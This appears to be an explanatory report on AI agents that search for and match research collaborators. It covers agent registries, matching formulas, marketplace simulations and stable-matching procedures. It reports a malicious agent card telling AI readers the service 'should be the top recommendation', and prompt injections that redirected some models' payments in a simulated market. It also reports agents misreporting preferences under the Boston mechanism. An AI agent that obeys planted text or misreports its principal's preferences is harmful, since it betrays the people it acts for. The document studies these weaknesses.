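An agent can use the fixed address to read a card only if it already knows which website to visit. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) pointed out that the A2A specification did not specify how an agent finds that website, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues still describe this as unspecified. Agents get website addresses from curated registries or from people who enter them by hand. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) reports that older agent systems relied on central registries tied to one platform, that newer protocols let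 anyone publish a file on the web, and that central registries are now returning. They are presumably returning because somebody has to collect the addresses.

For now there are few cards to collect. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Their count leaves out any cards that companies keep in internal directories, but an agent searching for statisticians by visiting websites would take a long time to find any.

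Two reviewers read all 310 cards and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency analysis service. Amid ordinary marketing text, it contained an instruction to any AI reading it that the service "should be the top recommendation". Searching agents read a card's description for information, and whoever writes the description can use it to influence them, even when the card has a valid signature.

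Software can catch some of this. Of the nine models tested, GPT-5.5 agreed best with the reviewers. It flagged 25 of the 28 doubtful cards but also about 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. On a separate set of artificial attacks, individual models caught between 26% and 92%. The reviewers judged only the text of the cards, so a harmless rating doesn't mean an agent can do what its card claims.

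Agent cards have a more basic limitation for matchmaking. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes A2A as a protocol for delegation, which helps an agent find another agent that can handle a task. The standard card accordingly lists what an agent offers, but it has no field for what Dr Reyes wants in return, when he is free or whom he refuses to work with. Version 1.0.1, from May 2026, lets people add their own kinds of data, so a matching service could define these fields. They would help only if both sides' agents used the same definitions.

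### Narrowing 8,000 profiles to five

Suppose the biologist's agent can search a registry of 8,000 researchers. It starts with her firm requirements, because a simple filter takes little computation. It removes anyone who has no time before March or who has to share project data with a sponsor. But most profiles won't mention either point, so the agent should record whether a person meets each requirement as "yes", "no" or "unknown", and remove only people with a clear "no". If it treated every "unknown" as a "no", it would favour people who write long profiles. Suppose 3,000 people remain.

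The agent then searches by similarity. A language model can turn each profile into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The agent keeps the 100 profiles whose embeddings are nearest to that of its search text. That text should describe the person the biologist needs, not the biologist herself, to avoid Yenta's mistake. The biologist writes about "gaps where equipment failed", whereas a statistician might write about "incomplete longitudinal data". Embeddings can connect some phrases like these, but the agent can also rewrite her request in a statistician's vocabulary and search again, which takes little compute.

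The searching agent scores the 100 candidates on how well each side would suit the other, then picks the best dozen to question. It should ask only about things that the profiles leave open and that might change the ranking, such as whether a candidate is free in February or has worked with data in which a fifth of the readings are missing. The candidates' agents can answer some questions from their own notes but have to pass others on to busy people, which is a good reason not to question all 100.

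The five people on the shortlist should have varied training, even if that means leaving out some of the highest scorers. If all five trained in the same clinical-trials group, and the biologist finds that the first one's methods don't suit her plants, the other four probably won't help either. For each person, the agent should report why it chose them and what it couldn't establish.

A suitable statistician has to pass every step. If the filter keeps 95% of the suitable people, the similarity search 70% and the scoring 80%, only 53% of them reach the questioning. The early steps should therefore keep doubtful profiles, because an unsuitable one takes only a little computing time to process, but the biologist will never hear about a suitable one that is dropped.

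### Why one side's score is not enough

Suppose the biologist would rate a famous statistician 0.9 out of 1, but he has only a 0.05 chance of accepting her project. She would rate a less well-known one 0.7, and that one has a 0.5 chance of accepting. If a refusal is worth nothing to her, the expected value of asking each is

famous statistician: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

less well-known statistician: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

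The second request is worth nearly eight times as much. The difference grows when the agent fills a whole shortlist. If five people decide independently and each has a 0.05 chance of accepting, the biologist has a 23% chance of at least one yes. If each has a 0.5 chance, she has a 97% chance.

If requests had no downside and she could make them one at a time, she would still do better to ask the famous statistician first. She would get 0.045 from him plus a 95% chance of going on to the second request, for a total of 0.3775, compared with 0.3725 in the opposite order. But she has to wait for his answer to get this tiny gain. If a week's delay loses her more than half a percent of the value of a perfect match, she should start with the likelier candidate. The calculation also leaves out the time he spends on requests, which matters once a thousand agents have made the same calculation.

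An agent can estimate the chance that a candidate will accept by looking at what they ask for in their profile and how often they have accepted similar requests. Past acceptance rates can be misleading, because someone may have turned down ten requests that were all bad. And if the agent wrongly decides that a person is unlikely to accept, it never asks them, so it never finds out that it was wrong. The same problem affects people with no record.

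### How CoWeaver scores scientists

CoWeaver, the matching system for scientists and AI agents, combines the requester's and the candidate's benefits in the formula given at the beginning. The requester's part starts from what she lacks. For each skill, Gu and colleagues subtract the requester's level from the level the task requires, and call the remainder a gap. The candidate's score is the share of these gaps that they cover:

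coverage = Σ wⱼ × min(gapⱼ, cⱼ) / Σ wⱼ × gapⱼ

Here cⱼ is the candidate's estimated level in skill *j* and wⱼ is how much the skill matters. Suppose the biologist's project requires 0.9 in missing data, where she has 0.2, and 0.8 in models for repeated measurements, where she has 0.3. Her gaps are 0.7 and 0.5. She already knows enough plant biology, so her gap there is zero and a candidate gets no credit for knowing it. A statistician with 0.8 in missing data and 0.3 in repeated measurements fills the whole 0.7 gap in the first skill and 0.3 of the 0.5 gap in the second. If both skills matter equally, his coverage is 1.0 out of 1.2, or 83%.

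The formula is flawed because it adds the two people's skills together, as if two beginners could do an expert's work. A colleague with exactly the biologist's skills would have 0.2 and 0.3 in the two statistical skills, so the formula would count him as covering 0.5 of the 1.2 she lacks, or 42%, although he knows nothing that she doesn't. If candidates were credited only for skill above the requester's own level, the colleague would score zero and the statistician 50%.

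The candidate's part of the score compares what the task offers, such as co-authorship or data, with what the candidate needs. CoWeaver caps the credit for each need, so a project that offers no publication can't make up for it by offering more data than the candidate needs. CoWeaver's hard constraints include consent, access to data, availability and conflicts of interest.

CoWeaver handles people with little or no record by storing an uncertainty with each skill estimate and adding a bonus to the scores of people whose estimates are least certain. The bonus is proportional to 1/√(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of earlier interactions, so with everything else equal, someone who has had eight interactions gets a third of a newcomer's bonus. Feedback after each match updates the estimates. This gives a junior researcher a way onto the shortlist, but learning by trial takes a lot of time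 and effort when each trial is a collaboration. In the tests, the standard method of trying every unknown candidate once used most of the 25 available rounds on 20 candidates. Gu and colleagues shortened this process by starting the system with a rough estimate of everyone's experience. They took that estimate from the true skill levels, whereas a real registry would have to get it from CVs.

In tests, their methods did only modestly better than choosing at random. Choosing the candidate who currently looked best reached about 98% of the highest possible score, and the version that gave newcomers a chance reached about 95%, compared with 90% for random choice. In the original set of tasks, 94% of candidates already had the maximum coverage score, so there was little to gain from choosing well.

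CoWeaver also found the best candidate in 75% of tasks, compared with 33% and 25% for two systems that Gu and colleagues adapted from other purposes. But each task had only three candidates, so a random pick would be right a third of the time. "Best" was also defined using the kind of capability score that CoWeaver is built to maximise. The tests therefore show that the software works as intended, but not whether the score picks good collaborators.

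In the second stage, two simulated people negotiate how to divide 100 points of effort between them, and the model then judges their personalities, working styles, goals and available time. Adding this stage lowered the capability score slightly, from 0.976 to 0.958 of the optimum, but doubled the share of tasks in which the chosen candidate had enough time, from 45% to 90%. However, the stage used the candidates' schedules directly, so comparing two calendars might have achieved much of this improvement without any simulated conversation.

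The simulation can also rate a pair as compatible because their conversation was polite. In one case, an agreeable requester and a strategic candidate negotiated a friendly agreement that gave the requester 40 points and the candidate 60. The judging model rated them a good match, at 0.74, but a separate negotiation benchmark that took fairness into account gave the same pairing 0.03. An agent that questions candidates on someone's behalf should consider the terms of the agreement as well as the tone.

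The survey behind CoWeaver's focus on complementary skills was also small. Of its 16 respondents, most of whom were undergraduates, 13 (81%) described their most important collaborator as complementary.

### A market with 100 customers and 300 businesses

*Magentic Marketplace*, by Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), is a larger test of how agents search, set in a simulated market where some agents represented customers and others represented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. A central server listed the businesses, carried the messages and handled payments, acting as both registry and broker.

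Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. A purchase satisfied the customer only if it included everything. The customer's gain was

gain = value × fit − price

where fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value was twice the average price of the items. If a meal cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 for the right one gained $22, and a customer who paid $18 at a restaurant without the parking she needed lost $18. Adding up these gains gives consumer welfare. The customers' agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

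The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models, and ran each experiment five times. They compared the agents with simple rules, such as ignoring the extras and picking the cheapest restaurant that had the right dishes.

With perfect search, each agent received the three best businesses for its customer and only had to question them and choose. Several leading models came close to the highest possible welfare and did better than someone who knew which businesses met every requirement but chose among them without looking at prices. In the realistic version, agents wrote their own queries and got pages of ten results based on menu items. The leading models still beat both random choice among restaurants with the right dishes and the rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web summary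 of the work, singles out GPT-5 as near the optimum even in this version. Performance dropped more for smaller models such as GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, which did well when they received the right three businesses but much worse when they had to find them.

In a Microsoft study, agents chose worse when they had more options. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare for every model, by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred, but its welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350.

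Bansal and colleagues suggest that extra conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the agent's working text and bring in more poor early offers, which it then accepts. That seems plausible, and it would explain why Gemini still did poorly when it contacted everyone. It also suggests that the biologist's agent should filter and score candidates with ordinary software and pass only the final dozen to the language model.

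Some businesses tried to cheat by claiming fake awards, inventing popularity or warning of food poisoning at their competitors. Others used prompt injection, planting text meant to change the behavior of an agent that reads it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but had some trouble with the most aggressive injections. Injected instructions often made GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b send every payment to the cheating business, and fake awards and popularity also misled the last two. A statistician's profile can likewise include an invented prize, which takes longer to check than an invented Michelin listing.

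### The first offer usually wins

The best-known result is *first-proposal bias*, the tendency to accept the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. In a separate test with three businesses, GPT-4o accepted the first offer every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time and GPT-OSS-20b 80%. Bansal and colleagues summarise the bias as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality.

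That range is rough, and it leaves out GPT-4.1, which accepted the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third one's 13%, a 4.5-fold advantage. All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 15 purchases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that would mean 14 first offers and one third offer, and switching one purchase from the first offer to the third would have more than halved the ratio.

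The phrase "over quality" may also overstate the result. In a companion test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a list, the three businesses were identical. If the offers in this test were identical too, an agent that took the first one lost nothing, and the test would show that agents don't wait but not that they pass up better offers. Still, agents that don't wait can't know what they will miss, and welfare fell in the experiment with longer lists, which suggests that they do miss better offers.

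Newer models have replaced all the models in the study. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the first-proposal test with models from 2026, and the closest tests measure slightly different things. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and showed each choice again with the order swapped. Five models, all small, picked the first hotel between 88% and 100% of the time, almost regardless of which hotel it was. Larger models such as GPT-5.4 responded to price and quality. But the hotels appeared together, so the test didn't measure whether a model would wait for another offer.

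Two other studies suggest that the underlying habit persists. *CAVEAT* (2026) examines shopping agents on websites that try to steer them, and finds that they often stop after comparing a few visible products that meet the basic requirements. Agents looked at one product 45 times out of 60 and never bought it, but when it was made more prominent, they looked at it all 60 times and bought it 48 times. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports a strong preference for whatever comes first. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated market in which agents trade on behalf of individuals, is a poor guide to what agents would do without being told, because it explicitly instructs them to compare competing offers before accepting one.

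A simple remedy is for the software around the agent to hold all replies until a deadline, shuffle them and present them together. This should remove much of the advantage of answering first, since Kireyev's results suggest that most current models can compare options that arrive at the same time. To check for any remaining advantage, the agent can compare the replies again in reverse order and re-examine any candidate whose rank changes.

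In Kireyev's hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a much smaller model, averaged $393 on the same tasks. The request left the trade-off between price and quality to the model. Where the biologist's profile leaves something open, her shortlist will similarly depend on which model her agent uses. She could run the last comparison on two models, then judge for herself the candidates on which they disagree.

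### What restaurants can show about collaborators

A restaurant will serve almost anyone, so the simulated businesses had no reason to turn a customer down, and the researchers measured only the customers' gains. The market also had no apparent limit on how many customers a business could take, so fifty customers' agents could choose the same restaurant and all fifty customers could be satisfied. Real contractors can take on only so many jobs, but the simulation didn't account for this. Collaborators have limited time too, and if fifty biologists' agents choose the same statistician, at least forty-nine of those searches will be wasted. An agent could also find out whether a restaurant had parking by asking, but it is hard to confirm that a statistician is patient with messy data before the work starts.

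The welfare results therefore don't carry over to collaborators, but the agents' weaknesses probably do, because stopping early, losing track in long lists and obeying planted text don't depend much on what an agent is searching for. Some of these weaknesses may do more harm in matchmaking. Restaurants' agents all reply within seconds, but people take days, and the best people are often the busiest. An agent that accepts the first suitable reply would favour statisticians who have automated agents or few commitments.

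A better test would let both sides refuse a match. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) includes a market where agents on one side choose whom to talk to and can then apply, and agents on the other side accept or reject them. This continues for up to 30 rounds. The market would also need to simulate slow replies to resemble the biologist's search, where candidates can take a week to answer.

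## Choosing the rule that decides who is paired with whom

A good statistician will appear on several biologists' shortlists but have time for only one or two of their projects. The agents can negotiate, with each pair free to agree at any time, or they can all send rankings of possible partners to a central procedure that computes all the pairs together. Negotiating agents can discuss terms and don't need anyone to run a central procedure, but the result may depend on who wrote first, since agents tend to take the first acceptable offer. A central procedure removes the advantage of writing first, but it can use only the rankings.

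### Three researchers and three laboratories

The best-known central procedure is *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each want to join a laboratory, and laboratories in Lund, Porto and Turin have one place each. Each person and each laboratory would rather have any match than none.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
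|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Porto | Lund | Turin |
| Ben | Porto | Turin | Lund |
| Chloe | Lund | Turin | Porto |
| Lund | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| Porto | Chloe | Ben | Ana |
| Turin | Ben | Chloe | Ana |

If the researchers do the applying, the procedure takes three rounds.

1. Ana and Ben apply to Porto, and Chloe applies to Lund. Porto prefers Ben, so it holds his application and rejects Ana. Lund holds Chloe's application.
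2. Ana applies to Lund, her second choice. Lund prefers her to Chloe, so it holds Ana's application and rejects Chloe.
3. Chloe applies to Turin, which has no other applicant. Everyone now has a place, and the held applications become final.

Ana goes to Lund, Ben to Porto and Chloe to Turin. The acceptance is "deferred" because Lund held Chloe's application in the first round without committing to her, so it could still choose Ana when she applied.

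In a *stable matching*, no two parties would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Ben has his first choice. Ana would prefer Porto, but Porto prefers Ben, and Chloe would prefer Lund, but Lund prefers Ana, so the matching is stable. The same holds for any set of rankings, because researchers apply to a laboratory only after every laboratory they like better has turned them down, and a laboratory replaces an applicant only with one it prefers. Any laboratory that a researcher would rather join therefore already has someone it prefers.

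Stability matters because people can walk away from a match. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino cite research by the economist Alvin Roth, who found that stable results are almost necessary for a centralised procedure to succeed. They also report that early unofficial offers became rarer in job markets and school systems that adopted stable procedures.

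If the laboratories make the offers instead, Lund chooses Ana, Porto chooses Chloe and Turin chooses Ben. Each person receives only one offer, so the procedure ends after one round. This matching is also stable, because every laboratory has its first choice and no reason to leave. But Ben now gets his second choice instead of his first, and Chloe gets her third instead of her second, while Porto and Turin each get their first choice instead of their second.

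Among all stable matchings, deferred acceptance always produces the best one for the side that proposes and the worst one for the side that receives proposals. Whoever runs a matching service therefore favours one side by deciding who proposes, and a recruitment platform that earns its money from employers has a reason to let employers propose.

### Who can safely tell the truth

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Deferred acceptance has this property for the proposing side. Ana had little chance at Porto, but she lost nothing by applying there first, because Lund could still accept her afterwards.

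Ana would have lost a lot under the Boston mechanism, which Boston once used to assign pupils to schools. It works the same way, except that every acceptance is immediately final. Porto would accept Ben in the first round and Lund would accept Chloe, leaving Ana with Turin, her last choice. If she had hidden her preference for Porto and ranked Lund first, she would have got Lund. Under such a rule, an agent has to guess what everyone else will do before deciding what to report.

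Even with deferred acceptance, researchers have to guess which laboratories would accept them if their lists are limited in length. If each researcher could name only one laboratory, Ana would get Lund by naming it but nothing if she named Porto. A service that asks for a "top five" to save its users time therefore gives up some of deferred acceptance's protection against this guessing.

The receiving side has no such protection. Suppose the researchers propose, and Porto falsely reports that it would rather leave its place empty than take anyone but Chloe. Porto rejects both Ana and Ben in the first round. Ana applies to Lund, which drops Chloe for her, and Ben applies to Turin. Chloe applies to Turin, which prefers Ben, and then to Porto. Porto gets its first choice instead of the second choice it would have got by telling the truth.

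The lie was risky because, if Lund had preferred Chloe to Ana, Chloe would have stayed with Lund and Porto would have ended up with nobody. To lie safely, Porto's agent needs to know the other parties' rankings, so the operator has a good reason to keep those rankings private. Changing the rule wouldn't solve the problem, because Roth proved that no procedure can be both stable and strategy-proof for everyone.

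### Why jobs and dating rarely use it

Central procedures of this kind assign medical graduates to hospitals and pupils to schools, but few job or dating platforms use them. Shahidi and colleagues say this is because the rankings are tiring to produce and expensive to collect. For example, sorting the 8,000 profiles in the biologist's registry would take at least 92,000 pairwise comparisons, or more than six working weeks at ten seconds each.

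An agent could produce the rankings from short written descriptions, as in Rusak and colleagues' experiment. Shahidi and colleagues suggest doing this for both employers and job seekers. Whether the rankings would be good enough depends on how fully people can describe what they want.

In *Optimal Matchmaking Strategy in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2023), the operations researcher Peng Shi compares four ways of running a market by how much communication each needs to reach a good result. A result counts as good if no two parties could each gain more than a small amount by leaving their partners for each other. Shi calls preferences *easy to describe* if a platform can infer them accurately enough from a standard questionnaire.

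| Whose preferences are easy to describe | Method that suits the market | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' | Customers search | Short-term rentals |
| Customers' | Providers search | Data entry |
| Neither side's | Both sides search | Childcare |
| Both sides' | The platform recommends a few matches | Furniture assembly |

*Matching versus menus* (2022), a blog post about Shi's paper, gives Uber as a simple case. Travellers want a nearby car soon, so Uber can match them without asking them much. TaskRabbit and Thumbtack, two of the platforms in Shi's paper, switched from letting providers bid for jobs to matching centrally in 2014 and 2018 respectively.

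Shi's reasoning starts from how often providers turn a customer down. A customer who can predict fairly well which providers will suit her, and at what price, needs to contact only a few, but she may have to contact hundreds if only one provider in 500 would agree to the terms she expects.

Searching from both sides can greatly reduce the number of contacts a market needs. Shi constructs a market with *n* customers and *n* providers in which each party is an especially good fit for only one in 2*n* of the other side, on average. If only one side searches, the market needs at least 0.47*n* contacts per customer, or 470 when *n* is 1,000. If providers first write to the few customers they can serve unusually cheaply, and customers then choose, it needs 1.5 contacts per customer. The number falls mostly because a customer who hears nothing from a provider can assume he would charge her the ordinary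 price, so she doesn't need to ask.

Shi built that market to illustrate the point and assumed that everyone answers truthfully. The analysis is still useful to the biologist. Her needs and a statistician's interests are both hard to put on a form, so her agent should look for statisticians while statisticians' agents look for projects like hers.

Language models may let more markets use central matching, because they can read descriptions that don't fit on a form. In Strange Loop Canon's simulated market, central matching could beat search once a model had read the customers' free text, provided that each message took up enough attention. When messages took little attention, search could still do better because customers refined their choices as they went along. A central procedure also can't use what two people will learn only by talking to each other, however well the model reads.

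A middle option is for the platform to decide who can meet whom and let participants choose among the people they can meet. *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (2021) proposes splitting a market into separate stars, in each of which one central participant can meet several others, who can meet only that participant. Finding the best possible design is computationally very hard, but the star design always achieves at least a quarter of the best design's welfare, and it did substantially better than that in simulations. The guarantee assumes symmetric preferences, meaning that a match is worth the same to both parties, which is doubtful if, for example, one gets a thesis from the collaboration and the other a line on a CV.

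### What happened when language models took part

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino compared negotiation with central procedures. In each market, either GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off or Gemini 2.5 Flash played five proposers and five receivers. They used five sets of preferences and presented each as a job market, as high-school admissions and as the allocation of nursery places. They ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 21,000 markets. All the agents knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to gain by lying.

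The researchers compared two forms of negotiation with five central procedures. In one form, the software paired proposers and receivers at random each round. In the other, proposers chose whom to approach.

| Procedure | How it forms pairs | How truthfully proposers' agents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Receivers hold the best application so far | Almost always truthful |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Cancels applications that displaced someone and then failed anyway, and runs deferred acceptance again | Slightly less truthful |
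| Boston | Every acceptance is final at once | Often untruthful, and often gained by it |
| Random serial dictatorship | Proposers pick in a random order | 99% to 100% truthful |
| Top trading cycles | Proposers swap places at which they have priority | Varied by model, mostly 70% to 90% for Gemini |

Deferred acceptance gave a stable matching in at least 86% of runs under every combination of model, preferences and setting. Random-pairing negotiation never exceeded 60%. When proposers chose whom to approach, most combinations stayed below about 70%, but three reached 99% or 100%, as good as deferred acceptance.

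The researchers also measured efficiency, which here means that no proposer could get a better partner without another proposer getting a worse one. Deferred acceptance doesn't guarantee this. In New York's school system, about 5% of pupils could have had a school they ranked higher. Random serial dictatorship was efficient in at least 99% of runs, compared with at most 46% for random-pairing negotiation. But random serial dictatorship ignores the receivers' preferences, so it would assign the biologist to a statistician who doesn't want her project.

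The agents were more truthful than people. For two of the sets of preferences, the researchers compared the agents with human subjects from an earlier experiment, whose instructions they had reused. Under deferred acceptance, 95% of the agents reported their true rankings, compared with about 55% of the people. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, 87% of the agents and about 70% of the people did. The agents were more truthful under deferred acceptance, as theory predicts, but people were more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted version, even though it isn't strategy-proof.

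One possible explanation is that the models learned the theory in training. Hoshino and colleagues found that some agents named the procedure and its best strategy in their reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither. Agents may therefore be less honest under a rule that a service invents than under a well-known one.

The exceptions also suggest that the agents didn't fully work out the rules. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, yet Gemini's agents misreported more often under it than under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, which isn't. GPT's agents did the opposite. The wording also mattered, even when the preferences and rules were identical. Averaged over all the procedures and both kinds of negotiation, 60% of the job markets had efficient results, compared with 67% of the school and nursery markets. GPT's agents misreported more when the prompt called them job seekers.

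Simpler questions might help. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) compares full rankings with a series of yes-or-no questions in simulated markets of four students and four schools. A student with top priority at one of the remaining schools is asked whether that school is her favourite of those left, and if she says yes, she gets the place immediately. An agent could pass such a question to its principal, who would find it much easier than ranking 50 laboratories.

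The gap between negotiation and deferred acceptance is probably smaller than it looks from these figures. A market counts as unstable if even one pair would rather be matched with each other, however good the other matches are. In the random-pairing version, accepting an application was also final, so a company with a decent applicant in the second round had to hire him or turn him down and hope to meet a better one later. Under deferred acceptance, it could have held his application and waited. A fairer test would let negotiating agents hold applications too.

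The experiment also left out strategic behavior by the receivers, who have the best reason to lie. In the central procedures, only the proposers submitted rankings and the software used the receivers' true preferences, so an employer's agent could not try Porto's trick. Some agents probably would have tried it, given how readily they exploited the Boston mechanism.

### When an agent gets a ranking wrong

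Every agent in these experiments received a "True Preference List" for its principal. A real agent has to infer the list from a profile, and strategy-proofness does not protect the principal if the agent infers it wrongly.

In the example where Ana, Ben and Chloe propose, suppose Ben's agent misreads his profile and ranks Turin above Porto, although he prefers Porto. Ana now applies to Porto, Ben to Turin and Chloe to Lund. With no conflicts, the procedure stops after one round, and all three pairs have changed. Ana and Chloe get their first choices, and Ben gets his second. Lund drops from its first choice to its second, and Porto gets Ana, its last choice.

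Ben and Porto would both rather be paired with each other, so the matching is unstable. The operator can't see this, because the matching is stable according to the rankings it received. Ben may find out months later, when he talks to someone from Porto. A negotiating agent might have found out sooner, since Porto could have written to Ben and his agent could have asked him about it.

Some mistakes do no harm. If Ben's agent had swapped Turin and Lund instead, the result would have been the same, because Ben never needed to apply to either. To decide which preferences to check, the operator could run the procedure once, swap the pairs of options each agent is least sure about, run it again, and ask people only about the swaps that changed the result. Ben would be asked about Porto and Turin, but not about Lund.

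Agents could also learn their principals' preferences from experience. *Learning Optimal Stable Matches in Decentralized Markets with Unknown Preferences* (Shah, Ferguson and Marden, 2024) gives a rule by which proposers who don't know their own preferences discover them by forming matches. The market tends towards the stable matching that is best for proposers, with no central procedure and no communication beyond the matches. This could work for freelance jobs that last an afternoon, but the biologist can't try out twenty statisticians, because each trial would take her a year.

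### Equal partners, teams and late arrivals

Deferred acceptance needs two separate sides, such as researchers and laboratories. The hospitals that want to pool records form a single group in which any two could be paired, so there may be no stable matching. Suppose hospital A prefers B to C, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B, and all three rank a fourth hospital, D, last. Whichever hospital is paired with D, one of the other two would rather be paired with it than stay with its current partner. For example, if A is paired with D and B with C, then C would leave B for A, and A would leave D for C.

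Teams of three cause similar trouble. Suppose the biologist needs both a statistician and a programmer, and neither is useful to her alone. A chemist needs only one of them and would rather have the statistician. The statistician prefers the biologist's project, the programmer prefers the chemist's, and both would rather have either project than none. If the biologist gets both, the programmer leaves for the chemist. The biologist's project then collapses, which frees the statistician, so the chemist drops the programmer and takes the statistician instead. The biologist makes them both an offer again, and they accept. No arrangement lasts, whatever procedure produced it. In practice a contract or a sense of obligation stops the cycle, so for teams, getting people to commit to a date may matter more than using a clever procedure.

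The procedure also treats the terms of a collaboration as fixed, although the biologist's ranking of a statistician may depend on whether he wants to be first author. Her agent could list him twice, once as first author and once not, but the lists grow quickly when there are several terms to settle.

Deferred acceptance also assumes that everyone is looking at the same time. Medical graduates apply on the same schedule, but biologists and statisticians become available whenever a grant arrives or a project ends. A service could collect requests and match them once a month, which would give it more possible pairs but lose the people who won't wait. Chen, Hu and Zhou (2026) study this trade-off for services such as ride-hailing, where suppliers can wait at a cost but customers leave unless they are matched promptly. In their model, the best central policy follows a threshold rule.

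The biologist's agent could set its own threshold for accepting a statistician. Suppose that if she waits a month, she has a 40% chance of finding one worth 0.9 to her, and will otherwise have to settle for one worth 0.3. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, so she should accept anyone available today who is worth more than 0.54. As March approaches, she has fewer chances left, so her agent should lower the threshold.

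## Preventing an overload of requests

When a biologist's agent writes to statisticians about collaborating, other people's agents are writing to the same statisticians. An agent can write a request in seconds, so it has little reason to stop at the five best candidates. If every agent contacts more than that, statisticians get more requests than they can read, and a request is weaker evidence that the person behind it is serious.

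### Why every seeker sends too many

Suppose a market has 200 seekers and 100 experts, and each expert can read 20 requests a week. If every seeker writes to five experts in a week, each expert gets ten requests on average and can read them all. If every seeker writes to all 100, each expert gets 200 requests and can read only a tenth of them.

The experts actually read more in the second case, 2,000 requests in total instead of 1,000, but they no longer benefit from the seekers' judgement. A seeker who can write only five requests picks the five people who suit her best, whereas the tenth that experts read out of a flood is more or less a random sample. Suppose a request has a 20% chance of leading to a promising conversation if it goes to one of her five best prospects and a 2% chance if it goes to anyone else, provided the expert reads it. She can then expect this many promising conversations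 a week:

| | Other seekers send 5 each | Other seekers send 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| She sends 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| She sends 100 | 2.9 | 0.29 |

Whatever the others do, she gets almost three times as many conversations by writing to everyone. But if they all write to everyone, she gets 0.29 conversations, compared with 1.0 if they all show restraint. The experts also read twice as much and have 71% fewer conversations. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A more loyal agent doesn't help, because sending 100 requests is best for its own principal.

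When people wrote their own letters, the work kept them from sending too many. An hour per letter was a crude limit, but it applied to everybody and made people think about whom to ask.

### What a letter no longer shows

If experts could read ten times faster, the congestion in this example would be solved, but requests would still tell them less about the sender than they used to. If the biologist discussed a detail of a statistician's paper on missing data, he could tell that she had read it and probably wanted to work with him in particular. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, such a message is informative because it takes less effort for people who have the quality it signals than for people who don't. An agent can now discuss a detail of every recipient's papers, so doing so is little evidence that the sender has read them or wants to work with that recipient in particular.

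Two studies of the freelance site Freelancer.com measured this loss. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application engaged with the job post, and they gave near-copies of a worker's other letters no credit for tailoring. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same difference in score helped only as much as bidding about $15 less.

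Before ChatGPT, the average applicant spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing one of these letters. Even so, workers wrote more tailored letters when they took longer, and among those who got the job, the ones who had taken longer were more likely to complete it successfully. When workers used the site's own AI writing tool, the letters that took longer were less tailored.

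The data also show congestion. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards, while the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to about 17. The number of workers applying grew by 46% and applications per worker by 23%, so the increase came more from additional applicants than from each worker applying more often. The study does not establish how much of this growth was due to AI.

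Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and removed the letters from it to estimate who would get the work if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because weaker workers tended to have lower costs and bid less. Most of the harm was to able workers, who lost jobs to cheaper competitors. The simulation is more extreme than the real market was in 2024, when employers still gave tailored letters some weight.

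*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the effects of a writing tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. Members on the more expensive plans could click a button to get a letter tailored to the job, and they sent more than three-quarters of these letters within a minute. The study used 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. It found that the link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52% after the tool was introduced.

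The link also weakened for letters written without the tool, by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so they trusted all tailored letters less, and workers who still spent time on each application gained less from the effort. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted the letters more than those who hadn't.

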